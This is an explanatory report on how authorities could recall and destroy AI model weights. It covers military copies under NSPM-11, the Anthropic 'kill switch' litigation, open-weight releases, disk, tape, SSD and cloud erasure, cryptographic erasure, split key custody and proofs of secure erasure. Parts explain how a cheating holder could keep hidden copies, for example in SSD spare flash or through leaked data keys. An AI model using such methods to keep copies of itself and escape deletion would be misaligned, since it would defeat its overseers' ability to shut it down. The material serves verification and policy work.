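Outsiders can't be sure which OpenAI models Los Alamos has. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* says the original agreement provided for "o1 or another o-series model". A later OpenAI page mentions only "advanced reasoning models". If a court ordered OpenAI to destroy o3 today, the public record wouldn't show whether Los Alamos still had a copy.

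Getting the files back would also be difficult. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. Drives from that network would presumably be classified, so the laboratory couldn't return them to OpenAI or show them to an inspector who lacks a security clearance. It would have to erase or shred them itself and vouch for the result. The order would also have to be addressed to the right party, since a private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the Energy Department.

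Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a simpler arrangement for work that is sensitive but not classified, in which a separate instance of ChatGPT runs in the laboratory's own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The weights are on Microsoft's machines, so a court could direct an order at Microsoft, which deals with such demands routinely.

In a lawsuit over the Pentagon's copies of Claude, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it loses access to the model once the Defense Department deploys it and has no "kill switch", according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). The department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly on the theory that the company could interfere with its models during military operations. Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, had earlier said that the company's staff could not log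 in to a military system to change or disable the model. Updates needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

Anthropic was trying to get rid of the label, so it had a strong incentive to play down its own powers. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court upheld the label by two votes to one in September, and that the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But a developer can influence a model through training and updates without having a remote switch, so the ruling doesn't contradict the technical claim. If the claim is right, Anthropic can't erase or count the military's copies. OpenAI may be in a similar position. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government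 Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let the Pentagon put its models on a classified network.

### NSPM-11 and the recall of military copies

President Trump made this lack of control policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security systems. It directs them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". According to Fudan University, analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations connect the clause with the Anthropic dispute.

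The sentence is ambiguous. If the words about approval apply to the whole list, a vendor could keep a way to disable a model as long as the government had a veto. If they apply only to modification, the vendor could not keep one. Either way, a vendor may not be able to switch off a military copy on its own authority.

If a court orders a developer to destroy every copy of a model that also runs on a military network, the developer can erase its own copies and ask the department to erase the others, but it can't carry out or check that erasure itself. Delivering the weights encrypted and keeping the key would let the developer make the department's copies unusable, but it would also give the developer a way to disable the model, which agencies must rule out under the memorandum. A developer that had accepted a contract with this restriction in good faith would therefore be unable to comply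 fully with the court's order.

The main sanction against vendors is the loss of business. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, even if those companies are only subcontractors. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that pulled one model in response to a court order might not count as a repeat violator, but few suppliers would want to take that risk.

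The government itself could still recall a model. The president could order every agency to erase it, and the agencies have the access they need. Congress could also require erasure by law, which would override the memorandum. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would run counter to the memorandum by requiring developers to maintain the ability to stop a model and cut off its users. If the bill passed and covered military systems, the agencies would have to rewrite their contracts to comply.

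Other parts of NSPM-11 are likely to increase the number of copies. It requires the defence and intelligence agencies to set up joint exchanges for data and models, accessible across several "enclaves" (separate secure networks). It also lets agencies customise commercial models and share the results. A model delivered to one network could therefore soon be on several, in more than one version, and the developer might know only about the first delivery. Further instructions are due in a classified annex, which a foreign or civilian inspector would not normally be allowed to see.

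The vendor clause is defensible because soldiers who rely on a system in combat can't have a supplier turning it off, and an attacker who broke into the supplier could use the same switch. But the government could have kept a recall mechanism that it controlled, for instance by requiring a register of military copies and a procedure for erasing them. NSPM-11's published text contains neither. The Gillibrand bill comes a little closer, since it would require named officials to have the practical ability to end the use of a high-risk system, but ending its use would not erase the weights.

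### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one has a list of the copies. The hosting site can count downloads, but one company's automated tests may account for a thousand of them. A downloaded file may also end up on many machines, and people pass files on directly, which leaves no record at the original site.

Authorities could still make a published model harder to get by ordering the large hosting sites, and the companies that offer it as a service, to remove it. Seven companies offered Kimi K3 on its first day. Some people who had already saved the files would lack the hardware to run them. K3's files total 1.56 TB, so holding them in GPU memory takes at least 20 H100s, before leaving any room for users' requests. Far fewer people can afford those GPUs than a drive that size. A ban would therefore reduce open use of the model for a time. It would do little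 to stop a government or criminal group that could buy or rent the machines, and anyone who kept the files would still have them when hardware got cheaper.

The developer may also be outside the jurisdiction of the authority that wants the model destroyed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Chinese companies have embraced open release. An American order could bind sites and users in the United States, but not a Chinese developer's servers in China.

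### Keeping fewer copies

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND advised developers to reduce the number of copies of their weights and centralise them on a few well-guarded systems. It defined five levels of security, the top two of which are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading state-backed hacking groups to the most capable nations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND strongly recommended confidential computing for these two levels, with protection against physical attack and code audited and signed in advance.

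RAND gave this advice to prevent theft, but it would help just as much with destruction, because nobody has to search a system that never received the weights. The advice suits full checkpoints and research copies best, since the few people who need them can work on central machines. It is much harder to apply to a public service, because a company can't answer millions of users from two or three servers.

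RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a way to run a model, as well as store it, under the highest level of protection. It describes purpose-built sites that divide their systems into strictly separate parts and let data cross some boundaries in only one direction. Developers could build these sites with existing technology. Because the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, not general use. An inspector would have fewer places to search at such a site, but would still need the owner to allow the inspection.

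Developers of ordinary commercial models are mostly under pressure to make more copies. Customers want fast answers wherever they are, cloud companies want the model in their own catalogues, and NSPM-11 calls for it on several government networks. A developer that followed RAND's advice strictly would lose sales.

### Which copies an order can reach

A court's power over a copy depends more on who controls it than on where the drive is. Suppose a US court orders an American developer to destroy a model whose weights it has never published. The developer must delete its researchers' copies and those on its servers, including servers it rents in Ireland or Japan. The court doesn't need either country's help for that, because the company can delete the files from California. But the court would need their help, or at least the building owner's, to send someone to inspect the drives.

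Local law can conflict with an order to destroy a copy. If an Irish court had ordered the developer to keep the same files as evidence, the two courts or governments would have to agree on which order took priority.

Destroying some copies requires another state's cooperation from the start. If a foreign cloud company runs the model as its own service, or a foreign government's institute is testing it, the American order doesn't bind them. The developer can ask them to destroy their copies or sue under its contract, but it may have to sue in a foreign court. A foreign government can also refuse. States generally don't let foreign courts seize their property, so no foreign court could enforce an order against the copy at Los Alamos either.

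Copies held by the US military present a similar difficulty. US law applies to them, but an order addressed to the developer doesn't bind the Pentagon, and the developer can't destroy the copies on its own. The authority would need the executive branch to agree, or a law or court order directed at the Pentagon. This may be the hardest case for an international verifier, because the government that signed the agreement could be holding the copy.

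A developer cannot recall published or stolen copies. Police may recover a particular stolen drive, but nobody can show that the thief hadn't copied it first. A developer may also believe that it still controls every copy after one has been stolen, as the five weeks at Fireworks suggest.

The best time for a developer to secure a right of recall is before it delivers the weights. At that point it can make a partner agree to erase them on demand, admit an inspector, pass the same terms on to its suppliers, and accept an encrypted file whose key the developer can withdraw. After delivery, the developer has little to bargain with except future updates, which a partner satisfied with its current model can do without.

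## Making a stored copy unrecoverable

Deleting a file removes the storage system's reference to it and lets the system reuse its space, while erasing a file makes the data itself unrecoverable. A developer that has found a copy of its model can usually delete it with one command. Depending on where the copy is stored, erasing it may mean overwriting the data for a day, destroying the storage medium in a furnace, or destroying an encryption key.

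华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), reprinted from the Procuratorate Daily, describes Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. An engineer surnamed Wang was secretly using his employer's computers for outside work and wanted more space. On the afternoon of 3 September 2024, he logged in to a cluster that his department had been told to leave. He opened another department's folder and, with full administrator rights, ran a command that deletes everything in a folder without asking for confirmation, then went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before staff traced it to his computer and stopped it. It deleted 89 TB, or about 1.5 GB per second, including models the company had built to generate 3D objects from text.

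The department stopped its other work for almost 20 days and recovered nearly all of the data, at a cost of about 204,000 yuan in wages and computing, or 2,300 yuan per terabyte. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and an appeal court upheld the sentence on 26 June 2026.

The newspaper doesn't explain how the staff got the data back. They may have found other copies, restored deleted files whose data was still on the drives, or rerun some of the processing. Prosecutors later advised the company to improve its backups, so they were probably not very good. Even so, someone with administrator rights and 17 hours failed to get rid of the data. A developer under a destruction order could run the same command in front of an inspector and recover its model within a month.

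### Clear, purge and destroy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades erasure methods by how hard it would be to recover the data. The current revision of its guidance, SP 800-88, replaced a 2014 version in September 2025. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the public draft of that revision, defines three levels.

| Level | Typical method | Whom it should stop | Can the drive be reused? |
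|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting every location that ordinary commands can reach | Someone using the drive's normal connection | Yes |
| Purge | The drive's own erase commands, or destroying its encryption key | A laboratory with the best current techniques | Usually |
| Destroy | Melting or burning the drive | The same laboratory | No |

Clearing is too weak for a frontier model, because governments with good laboratories might want to recover the weights. The order should require purging, or destruction if a drive has failed and no longer accepts commands. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that shooting or bending a drive may leave parts of it readable. They would use shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, since drives now pack so much data into a small area. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, twice the size of a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter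 model, so a complete copy could survive a shredder that leaves chips intact.

An order should also name the technical standard the developer must follow. According to NIST's notice announcing the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the guidance no longer gives detailed techniques for most kinds of media. It instead recommends the engineering standard IEEE 2883, specifications from the National Security Agency, or a standard the organisation itself has approved. That last option is reasonable for a company disposing of old laptops, but a developer that wanted to keep its model could approve a weak standard.

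NIST wrote the guidance for owners who want their data gone and worry that strangers will find it on a discarded drive. The draft assumes the owner knows where its sensitive data is and does not cover how to find it. Under a destruction order, the owner may be the party most likely to want the data back, and it may not know where all the copies are.

### Hard disks and tape

Hard disks are the easiest medium to erase by overwriting, because when software writes to a numbered location, the disk normally re-magnetises the same physical area as before. One complete pass is enough. Older procedures called for as many as 39, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the extra passes because they add very little protection. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) noted that nobody had publicly demonstrated bulk recovery of data from an overwritten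 hard disk. The main exception is any area the disk has retired as faulty, which may still hold old data that ordinary write commands can no longer reach.

Overwriting a 20 TB disk at 250 MB per second takes about 22 hours, and overwriting 400 such disks in parallel takes no longer.

Overwriting a single checkpoint is harder than overwriting a disk. The Hadoop file system that ByteDance uses doesn't let anyone change the middle of an existing file. If an engineer replaces a checkpoint with a file of zeros, the system writes the zeros to new blocks and deletes the old ones, which leaves the weights on the disks until other data overwrites them. To destroy the weights, the engineer would have to delete the checkpoint and then fill all the free space on every server, or move everything else off the disks and wipe the disks completely.

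Deleting a file from tape usually changes only the backup software's catalogue and leaves the data on the tape, which is often in a warehouse. A common LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 TB, enough for a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. Software can't replace one file in the middle of a tape without losing the files after it, so operators normally wait until everything on the tape has expired and then reuse it from the beginning. If the new data fills only a third of the tape, the old data remains on the other two-thirds, past the new end mark.

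To erase a tape, an operator has to burn it, degauss it, or overwrite its full length, which takes about 12 hours for an LTO-9 cartridge. Degaussing exposes a magnetic medium to a magnetic field strong enough to scramble the data on it. Chandramouli and Hibbard caution that some newer magnetic media need a stronger field than existing degaussers produce, so the operator has to match the degausser to the medium.

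### Solid-state drives

An SSD can't overwrite data in place. Its flash memory is divided into blocks of pages (64 to 256 per block in the chips that Wei and colleagues examined). Writing to a page can only change 1s to 0s. To change 0s back to 1s, the drive has to erase the whole block, including any pages that are still in use.

When a computer overwrites a file on a solid-state drive, the drive's controller writes the new data to an empty page and updates an internal map so that the old address leads to the new page. The old page keeps its contents until the controller erases its block. The computer can no longer read that page, but anyone who takes the drive apart can read it from the chip.

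Wei and colleagues measured how much data survives on drives after erasure. They filled drives with a recognisable pattern, applied an erasure method, then dismantled the drives and read the chips directly. Their reading device cost $1,000 to build, and they thought a simpler one would cost $200. The drives had 6 to 25 per cent more memory than their advertised capacity, which left room for old data. In one trial with 1,000 small files, the chips held up to 16 old copies of some of them.

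| Method | What Wei and colleagues found on SSDs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion of a file | 4.3 to 91.3% of the file remained |
| Overwriting the file with pseudorandom data | 6.2 to 75.7% remained |
| Overwriting the file 35 times, by a method published in 1996 | 0.8 to 4.3% remained |
| Deleting files, then overwriting the free space 100 times | 79 to 87% remained |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still had about 1% after 20 |
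| The drive's built-in erase command | Worked reliably on 4 of the 7 drives they could check |
| Degaussing the chips | All the data remained |

One of the three drives that failed the built-in command test reported that the erasure had succeeded, but all the data was still there and the computer could open the file system as usual. On the other two, the command worked only if somebody had recently reset the drive, but they reported the failure correctly.

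The discarded drives from a modest number of servers could together hold essentially the whole model, even if each keeps only a few per cent of the weights, which are useless alone. A popular service may keep the same file on thousands of drives. If each of n drives independently keeps a random fraction p of the file, the share that survives on none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 4 per cent, three drives would together be missing 88 per cent of the file, 100 drives would be missing 1.7 per cent, and 200 drives 0.03 per cent.

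This calculation is pessimistic because drives of the same type running the same software might all keep the same parts of the file, and someone would have to collect the drives and put millions of fragments in order. But the developer can avoid the risk by purging each server's drives completely instead of overwriting the model file on them.

Newer drives still leave old data behind. *Security of IoT Device* (Ahn and Lee, 2022) examines TRIM, the command an operating system uses to tell a drive which data its user has deleted. The drive could erase that data at once, but every erasure wears out the memory a little, so Ahn and Lee expect manufacturers to make drives erase infrequently. Wei and colleagues had proposed a gentler method called scrubbing, which avoids erasing the block by changing the remaining 1s on an old page to 0s. According to Ahn and Lee, other researchers showed in 2020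 that they could partly recover data after scrubbing.

The 2011 failure rates probably don't apply to the drives in today's data centres, since manufacturers have had 15 years to fix their erase commands. But Wei and colleagues' advice to test each implementation before trusting it is still sound. A cluster may have thousands of identical drives, and if their erase command has a fault, it will fail on all of them. Erasing a few drives of each model and software version, then taking them apart to check for remaining data, would catch such a fault cheaply.

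Purging also affects whatever else is on the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that manufacturers' erase commands generally work on the whole device. They prefer to erase everything because it is hard to confirm that no sensitive data has spilled outside a chosen area. A training cluster mixes pieces of many files on each drive, so the developer would first have to move the data it is allowed to keep, and somebody would need to check that no weights had moved with it.

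### Deleting a checkpoint from the cloud

Customers of a cloud storage service can't access the drives directly. They can only ask the provider's software to delete a file, and several features designed to protect customers from mistakes delay or prevent the deletion.

If a checkpoint is in cloud storage with versioning on, an ordinary delete request only hides the file. To destroy it, the developer has to list every version and delete each one individually.

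The service may then keep the deleted file for a further period, a feature called soft delete. When Google introduced it for Cloud Storage in 2024, the default period was seven days, and customers could extend that to 90 days or turn the feature off. Microsoft's Azure has let customers choose any period from one day to a year. Until the period ends, anyone with the right permission can restore the file, so deletion at most makes the model temporarily unavailable.

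A retention lock can delay deletion for much longer. Companies lock important files so that an intruder or an angry employee can't destroy them. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, even the account owner can't delete a locked file or shorten the lock without closing the whole account. If the developer locked the checkpoint for a year on 1 January, it can't comply with the order before the following January unless it closes the account.

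The developer then has to repeat these steps in every other region that holds a replica, and each region may have its own soft-delete period and locks.

After the customer can no longer restore a file, the provider still has to free the space on its drives and wait for its own backups to expire. Google's standard contract terms have allowed up to 180 days for deletion, which would run until 28 August if counted from 1 March. The checkpoint is gone only when the longest waiting period has ended. Providers sometimes change these periods, and customers control many of the settings, so a verifier would need the account's actual settings on the date of the order.

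Even then, the customer has no evidence about the drives themselves, where fragments may remain until other data overwrites them. The provider is unlikely to shred drives that also hold other customers' files. Chandramouli and Hibbard conclude that destroying the encryption key may be the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage. They advise organisations to understand their options before storing sensitive data there. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation by the storage trade association SNIA, lists a standard for erasing data in cloud and virtual storage as still under development.

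### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. It takes a fraction of a second, however large the file is.

Large storage systems normally use two layers of keys. Take the 500 checkpoints of 5 TB each from the training run described earlier. For each checkpoint, the software generates a random 256-bit data key, K, and uses it to encrypt the file. It sends K to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key, M, and never releases it. The module encrypts K with M, which engineers call wrapping the key, and sends back the result. The software saves the wrapped key beside the checkpoint and wipes the unwrapped one from memory. With E for encryption, the storage system now holds two things:

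- C = E(K, checkpoint), which takes up 5 TB
- W = E(M, K), which takes up a few dozen bytes

To load the checkpoint, a machine sends W to the module, gets K back and uses it to decrypt C. If the developer destroys M, nobody can unwrap any of the 500 data keys, and all 500 checkpoints become unreadable. Destroying those 32 bytes has the same effect as overwriting 7.5 petabytes, the total size of the checkpoints with three replicas of each.

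Unlike methods that work drive by drive, cryptographic erasure also reaches copies that nobody has found, an advantage that matters more than its speed. A drive on a repair bench, a forgotten snapshot and a tape in a warehouse all become unreadable at the same moment, provided they hold only encrypted data whose keys depend on M.

The developer has to decide in advance how many files each master key should protect. If several checkpoints share a master key and the developer wants to erase only one, it can't destroy the master key, so it has to destroy every copy of that checkpoint's wrapped key. But the storage system has replicated the wrapped key along with the checkpoint, so finding those copies is the same problem as finding every copy of the checkpoint, only with smaller files. If one master key protects every model the company owns, destroying it would make them all unrecoverable. The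 developer would first have to wrap the data keys of the models it wants to keep with a new master key, and a verifier would have to check that no key for the model being destroyed was wrapped with them. Using a separate master key for each model avoids both difficulties.

### When destroying the key is enough

Cryptographic erasure works only if the data was encrypted from the first write. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule it out if sensitive data was on the drive before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether it was. Encrypting an existing checkpoint on an SSD writes the encrypted version to new pages and may leave the original on the old ones. A developer that turned on encryption halfway through a training run could use this method only for the checkpoints saved after that point.

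There must also be no unencrypted copy anywhere else, which is hard to ensure because GPUs calculate with unencrypted weights. Every machine that has run the model may have a readable file on a local drive, so the developer has to shut those machines down and purge their drives. Programs may also save the contents of memory to a file when they crash, and that file could include part of the model.

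Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, and a careful developer will have several. If it had only one security module and that module failed, it would lose everything it had trained, so it will sensibly keep backups of the master key in other modules and other buildings. If any of these backups survives, the erasure fails. Chandramouli and Hibbard would not trust cryptographic erasure for devices whose keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is highly confident about where and how it stored them. They are also wary of encryption done purely in software, which tends to leave keys where other programs can read them. NIST reports that the final version clarifies when organisations may rely on keys managed outside the storage device, which would include the arrangement described here.

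Cloud key services also delay the deletion of keys. Amazon's has made customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it deletes a master key. Nobody can use the key during that time, but the customer can still cancel the deletion, so the model remains recoverable.

The data keys can leak too. Each machine that loads a checkpoint receives K, and if a program saves K to a file, destroying M doesn't protect that checkpoint. K is only 32 bytes long, so an employee could copy it on paper. The encrypted checkpoint might stay in storage for years and appear unrecoverable, even though anyone with a copy of K could decrypt it.

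Finally, the encryption has to remain secure for as long as the model would be dangerous, because the encrypted data still exists. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need around 10⁵¹ years to find a random 256-bit key. An attacker would look for a shortcut, such as a flaw in the cipher or a faulty generator that produced predictable keys. A dishonest developer could create such a shortcut by deriving its supposedly random keys from a memorable phrase. If the system wraps its data keys with public-key encryption that a large quantum computer could break, the master key may also be recoverable one day.

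These weaknesses are a good reason to purge the drives after destroying the key. Destroying the key immediately disables the copies that nobody has found, and purging the drives within reach protects against a lost key or a broken cipher. Wei and colleagues describe an SSD design called SAFE that combines the two steps. The drive wipes its internal key, erases every block, and then enters a state in which someone can take it apart and confirm the blocks are empty. They argue that a drive that only wipes its key can't be checked this way, because encrypted data looks the same whether or not the key still exists.

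### Sharing the master key with an authority

A developer and an authority could split the master key so that neither can use it alone, much as in the sealed custody described earlier, but with simpler arithmetic because there are only two holders. The developer holds a random 256-bit number, D, and the authority holds another, A. The master key is M = D ⊕ A, where each bit of M is 1 if the corresponding bits of D and A differ and 0 if they match. Someone who has only D knows nothing about M, since every possible M corresponds to some value of A.

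The arrangement appeals to the authority because it would let the authority terminate the model by destroying A, without the developer's cooperation, a warrant to enter the data centre, or a list of the drives that hold the model. If it worked perfectly, it would be the nearest thing to a real kill switch.

Giving either side this power creates two problems. An official could destroy the model by accidentally losing A. The developer could also destroy D to get rid of evidence, leaving the weights as unrecoverable as if the authority had ordered their destruction. Adding a court as a third holder, with any two shares enough to rebuild the key, deals with both problems. The key would survive the loss of one share, and terminating the model would require two holders to destroy theirs. But the authority and the court could then open the model without the developer, and a company worried about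 its trade secrets might reasonably object to that.

To stop the developer from keeping a copy of M, the security module should create M internally while representatives of both sides watch, and should require both sides' approval before using it.

That approval is hard to combine with everyday use. At ByteDance's rate of testing, an authority that had to approve each loading of a checkpoint would receive about 120 requests a day from evaluations alone, and it would almost certainly automate its approval. Once it has approved a request, the weights are unencrypted on the developer's machine, where an employee with enough access can save them unencrypted or under a different key. Releasing keys only to protected hardware, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, would make this harder but would also obstruct research.

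Split custody therefore suits a retired model much better than one in service. Once nobody is running the model, the authority has few requests to approve, and each is unusual enough to investigate. But an authority will typically ask for a share of the key only after a model has turned out to be dangerous. Destroying A would have no effect on copies made before then unless the developer had encrypted them under the shared key and erased the originals.

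## Proving to an outsider that a machine has been erased

An outsider who didn't watch a developer erase its drives has only the developer's word that they were erased. Copying ordinary data leaves no trace, so a server cannot directly prove that it kept no secret backup, as Coiteux-Roy and Wolf point out in *Proving Erasure* (2019). They propose storing data as quantum states mixed with trap bits that a reader would probably disturb. This scheme is only partly secure, since someone who reads just a few bits will often escape notice. It also requires the data to be in quantum form from the start, which rules it out for model weights.

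It is easier to prove that a machine has been erased, because its memory is finite. In a proof of secure erasure, a verifier establishes that all of that memory is full of other data, which leaves no room for the model.

### Filling the memory and asking for it back

The idea comes from Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). They wanted to remove malware from small devices, such as wireless sensors, without trusting anything an infected device reported about itself.

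In one simple protocol, the verifier sends the device enough random bits to fill its memory. The device stores them and then sends them all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit must have used its whole memory to hold them, no matter how fast its processor is.

Sending everything back doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik replaced the reply with a short checksum. The checksum needs a key, which is the last bits of the random data, so the device can't start calculating until it has received everything and has to store the data in the meantime. With an ordinary hash, a compromised device could process each piece of data as it arrived and then discard it.

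The verifier can also check a random sample of the blocks. If a cheater fails to store a fraction f of the blocks, t random checks will all miss the gap with probability (1 − f)ᵗ. In one example, a cheater hides something in 1 per cent of a device's 5,120 blocks, and the verifier makes 512 checks. The formula gives a 99.4 per cent chance of catching the cheater (the paper's figure is 99.94).

In a test of the method on a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data by radio took about 59 seconds, and computing the checksum took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function.

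The proof holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, nobody has modified the hardware, and a small read-only memory holds the program that runs the test. The device must also get no help from any other machine during the test, which Perito and Tsudik suggested enforcing by jamming its radio. *Almost Universal Hash Families are also Storage Enforcing* (Husain, Ko and colleagues, 2012) showed that a broad class of simple hash functions could do the checking, and that the read-only memory isn't strictly necessary. It still assumed that the device couldn't reach any outside storage.

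An AI server meets these conditions poorly. It has fast links to thousands of other servers, its drives are removable, and its owner may be the one trying to cheat. It also has far more memory to fill. samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, an account of tests by the engineering company Amodo Design, estimates that sending 500 TB of random data to a full rack over a standard 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours.

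### Computing the fill from a short seed

The verifier can avoid that transfer by sending a short seed from which the machine computes the fill itself. But a cheater could then keep the seed and the model, and recompute whichever piece the verifier asked for. To prevent this, the verifier has to make missing pieces slow to recompute and allow very little time for an answer.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed a protocol that does both:

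1. **Fill.** The verifier sends a seed that determines a hash function, H. The prover uses H to compute a long series of values, called labels, and fills its memory with them.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier picks a location at random and asks for the label stored there.
3. **Timeout.** The prover must return the right label within a fixed time. The verifier repeats the challenge many times, with a new location each time.

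The labels belong to the nodes of a graph, a network of points joined by one-way links with no loops. The nodes that link into node n are its parents, and its label is

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

where p₁ to pₖ are the parents. A node without parents gets L(n) = H(n). Nobody can compute a label without first having the labels of all its parents.

The shape of the graph matters. If it were a simple chain, in which each node's only parent was the node before it, a cheater could keep every hundredth label and delete the rest, freeing 99 per cent of its memory. It could then rebuild any missing label with at most 99 hashes, which takes a modern processor a few microseconds.

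Bursuc and colleagues therefore use a depth-robust graph, which has many more links. Suppose the prover is meant to store μ labels. If someone removes any set R of fewer than μ nodes, at least μ − |R| of the nodes whose labels the prover should have stored still lie at the end of a path of γ or more nodes. In practice, if a cheater stores 5 per cent too few labels, at least 5 per cent of the possible challenges require γ or more hashes to answer. It has to compute these hashes in order, because each needs the result of the one before, so extra processors are little help.

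The protocol is secure when q < γ, where q is the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the timeout. Under that condition, a cheater that stores a fraction s of the labels passes r rounds with probability about sʳ. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, a device with 100 KB of memory keeps a 6 KB program, which leaves room for 94% of the labels. Its chance of passing 112 rounds is 0.94¹¹², or about one in a thousand.

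The number of challenges needed is also manageable for a model. A 0.5 TB inference copy would take up 3.3 per cent of a server with 15 TB of disk, and about 200 challenges would reduce its chance of going unnoticed to one in a thousand. Spreading the copy over 1,000 such servers wouldn't help the developer, because one wrong answer anywhere exposes the copy. The verifier would need about 207,000 challenges in total, still about 200 per server.

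Bursuc and colleagues' prototype showed that the graph could be computed in almost no extra memory, but it simulated erasing only 32 KB, which took a quarter of a second on a desktop computer. They did not test the timed challenges.

### Amodo's tests

Amodo tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Some of its figures are measurements, and others are projections for a compute tray (one server in a rack) of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system.

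| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory filled on the Raspberry Pi | Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | Measured |
| Hashing speed for the server's main memory | 40.9 million per second | Measured |
| Time to fill a 1 TB SSD | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Time allowed for an answer | 1 ms | Assumed |
| Hashes a cheater can compute in that time (q) | 40,900 | Calculated |
| Hashes needed to rebuild a label (γ) | 65,536 | Chosen to exceed q |
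| Time to wipe a GB200 tray without its disks | 43 minutes | Projected |
| Time to wipe a GB200 tray with 15 TB of disk | Over 24 hours | Projected |

On the Raspberry Pi, the main difficulty was getting access to all of the memory. An operating system normally decides where a program's data goes, may move it to disk without notice, and kills programs that use too much memory. Amodo built a stripped-down version of Linux that contained the erasure program and loaded it over the network. When the program overwrote memory that the system needed, the machine crashed.

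On the server, the difficulty was the amount of computation. Filling 130 GiB takes 4.4 billion 32-byte labels, but the server has to compute 9.1 trillion, about 2,000 for each one it keeps. The rest are intermediate steps that are too easy to recompute to be worth storing. At the measured speed, computing a single graph would take 61 hours. Amodo's first published results left out part of the requirement to store only the hard labels, which made wiping look faster than it is. samdorey acknowledges the mistake, and these figures come from the corrected version.

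Amodo reduced the time by dividing the memory into many small graphs. The number of intermediate labels per stored label grows roughly with (log₂ μ)², so replacing one graph of about 2³² stored labels with graphs of 2¹⁶ cuts the work per stored label to about a quarter. The server's 32 processor threads can also work on different graphs at once. The verifier does less work too, because it needs to compute only the graphs it intends to query.

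The graphs can't be made arbitrarily small, because a smaller graph has shorter paths. In Amodo's construction, γ equals the number of stored labels and must be a power of two. With q at 40,900, the smallest permissible γ is 65,536. That leaves a modest safety margin, since a processor that hashed 60 per cent faster than the verifier believed could rebuild missing labels in time. Shortening the timeout to 0.1 ms would help a lot, because q would fall to 4,090.

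Disks are much slower to fill than memory. Amodo's SSD was advertised as writing 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second. The 24-hour projection assumes the 15 TB of disk in a GB200 tray would fill at that speed. If the tray had eight drives and could fill them all at once, filling them might take about three hours.

These times matter less for a destruction order than for Amodo's purpose, which is to catch hidden work in data centres that stay in use. That requires repeated wipes, and losing a day to each one would be intolerable. A model has to be destroyed only once, and a developer can spare a day for that. The 43-minute figure is also less important here, because it covers only memory that loses its contents without power, and an inspector could confirm that this memory was erased by watching someone switch the machines off. A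 copy of the model would survive on the disks, so a verifier has to run the slow part of the test.

### Storage that the fill doesn't reach

A developer that declares 15 TB of storage on a server with 16 TB can fill the declared part honestly and keep two 4-bit copies of the model in the remaining 1 TB. The verifier therefore can't rely on the capacity the machine reports. Somebody has to open the case, identify every component that stores data, and check each one against the manufacturer's specifications.

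Even filling the drives doesn't account for the spare flash that SSDs have beyond their advertised capacity, because data written through a drive's normal connection never occupies all of this spare area at once. On 15 TB of drives, a reserve of 7 per cent is about 1 TB. An unmodified drive would leave only fragments of old files there, but a capable state could rewrite the drive's control software to hide a whole model in the reserve. Cankaya's MIRI draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists leftover flash capacity as an open research question.

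A proof of secure erasure is therefore no substitute for the purging described earlier. Bursuc and colleagues likewise distinguish erasure tools, which are meant to defeat a laboratory that examines the drive afterwards, from their own protocol, which shows only that a machine filled its memory with the right data. A careful verifier would require both purging and a proof of erasure.

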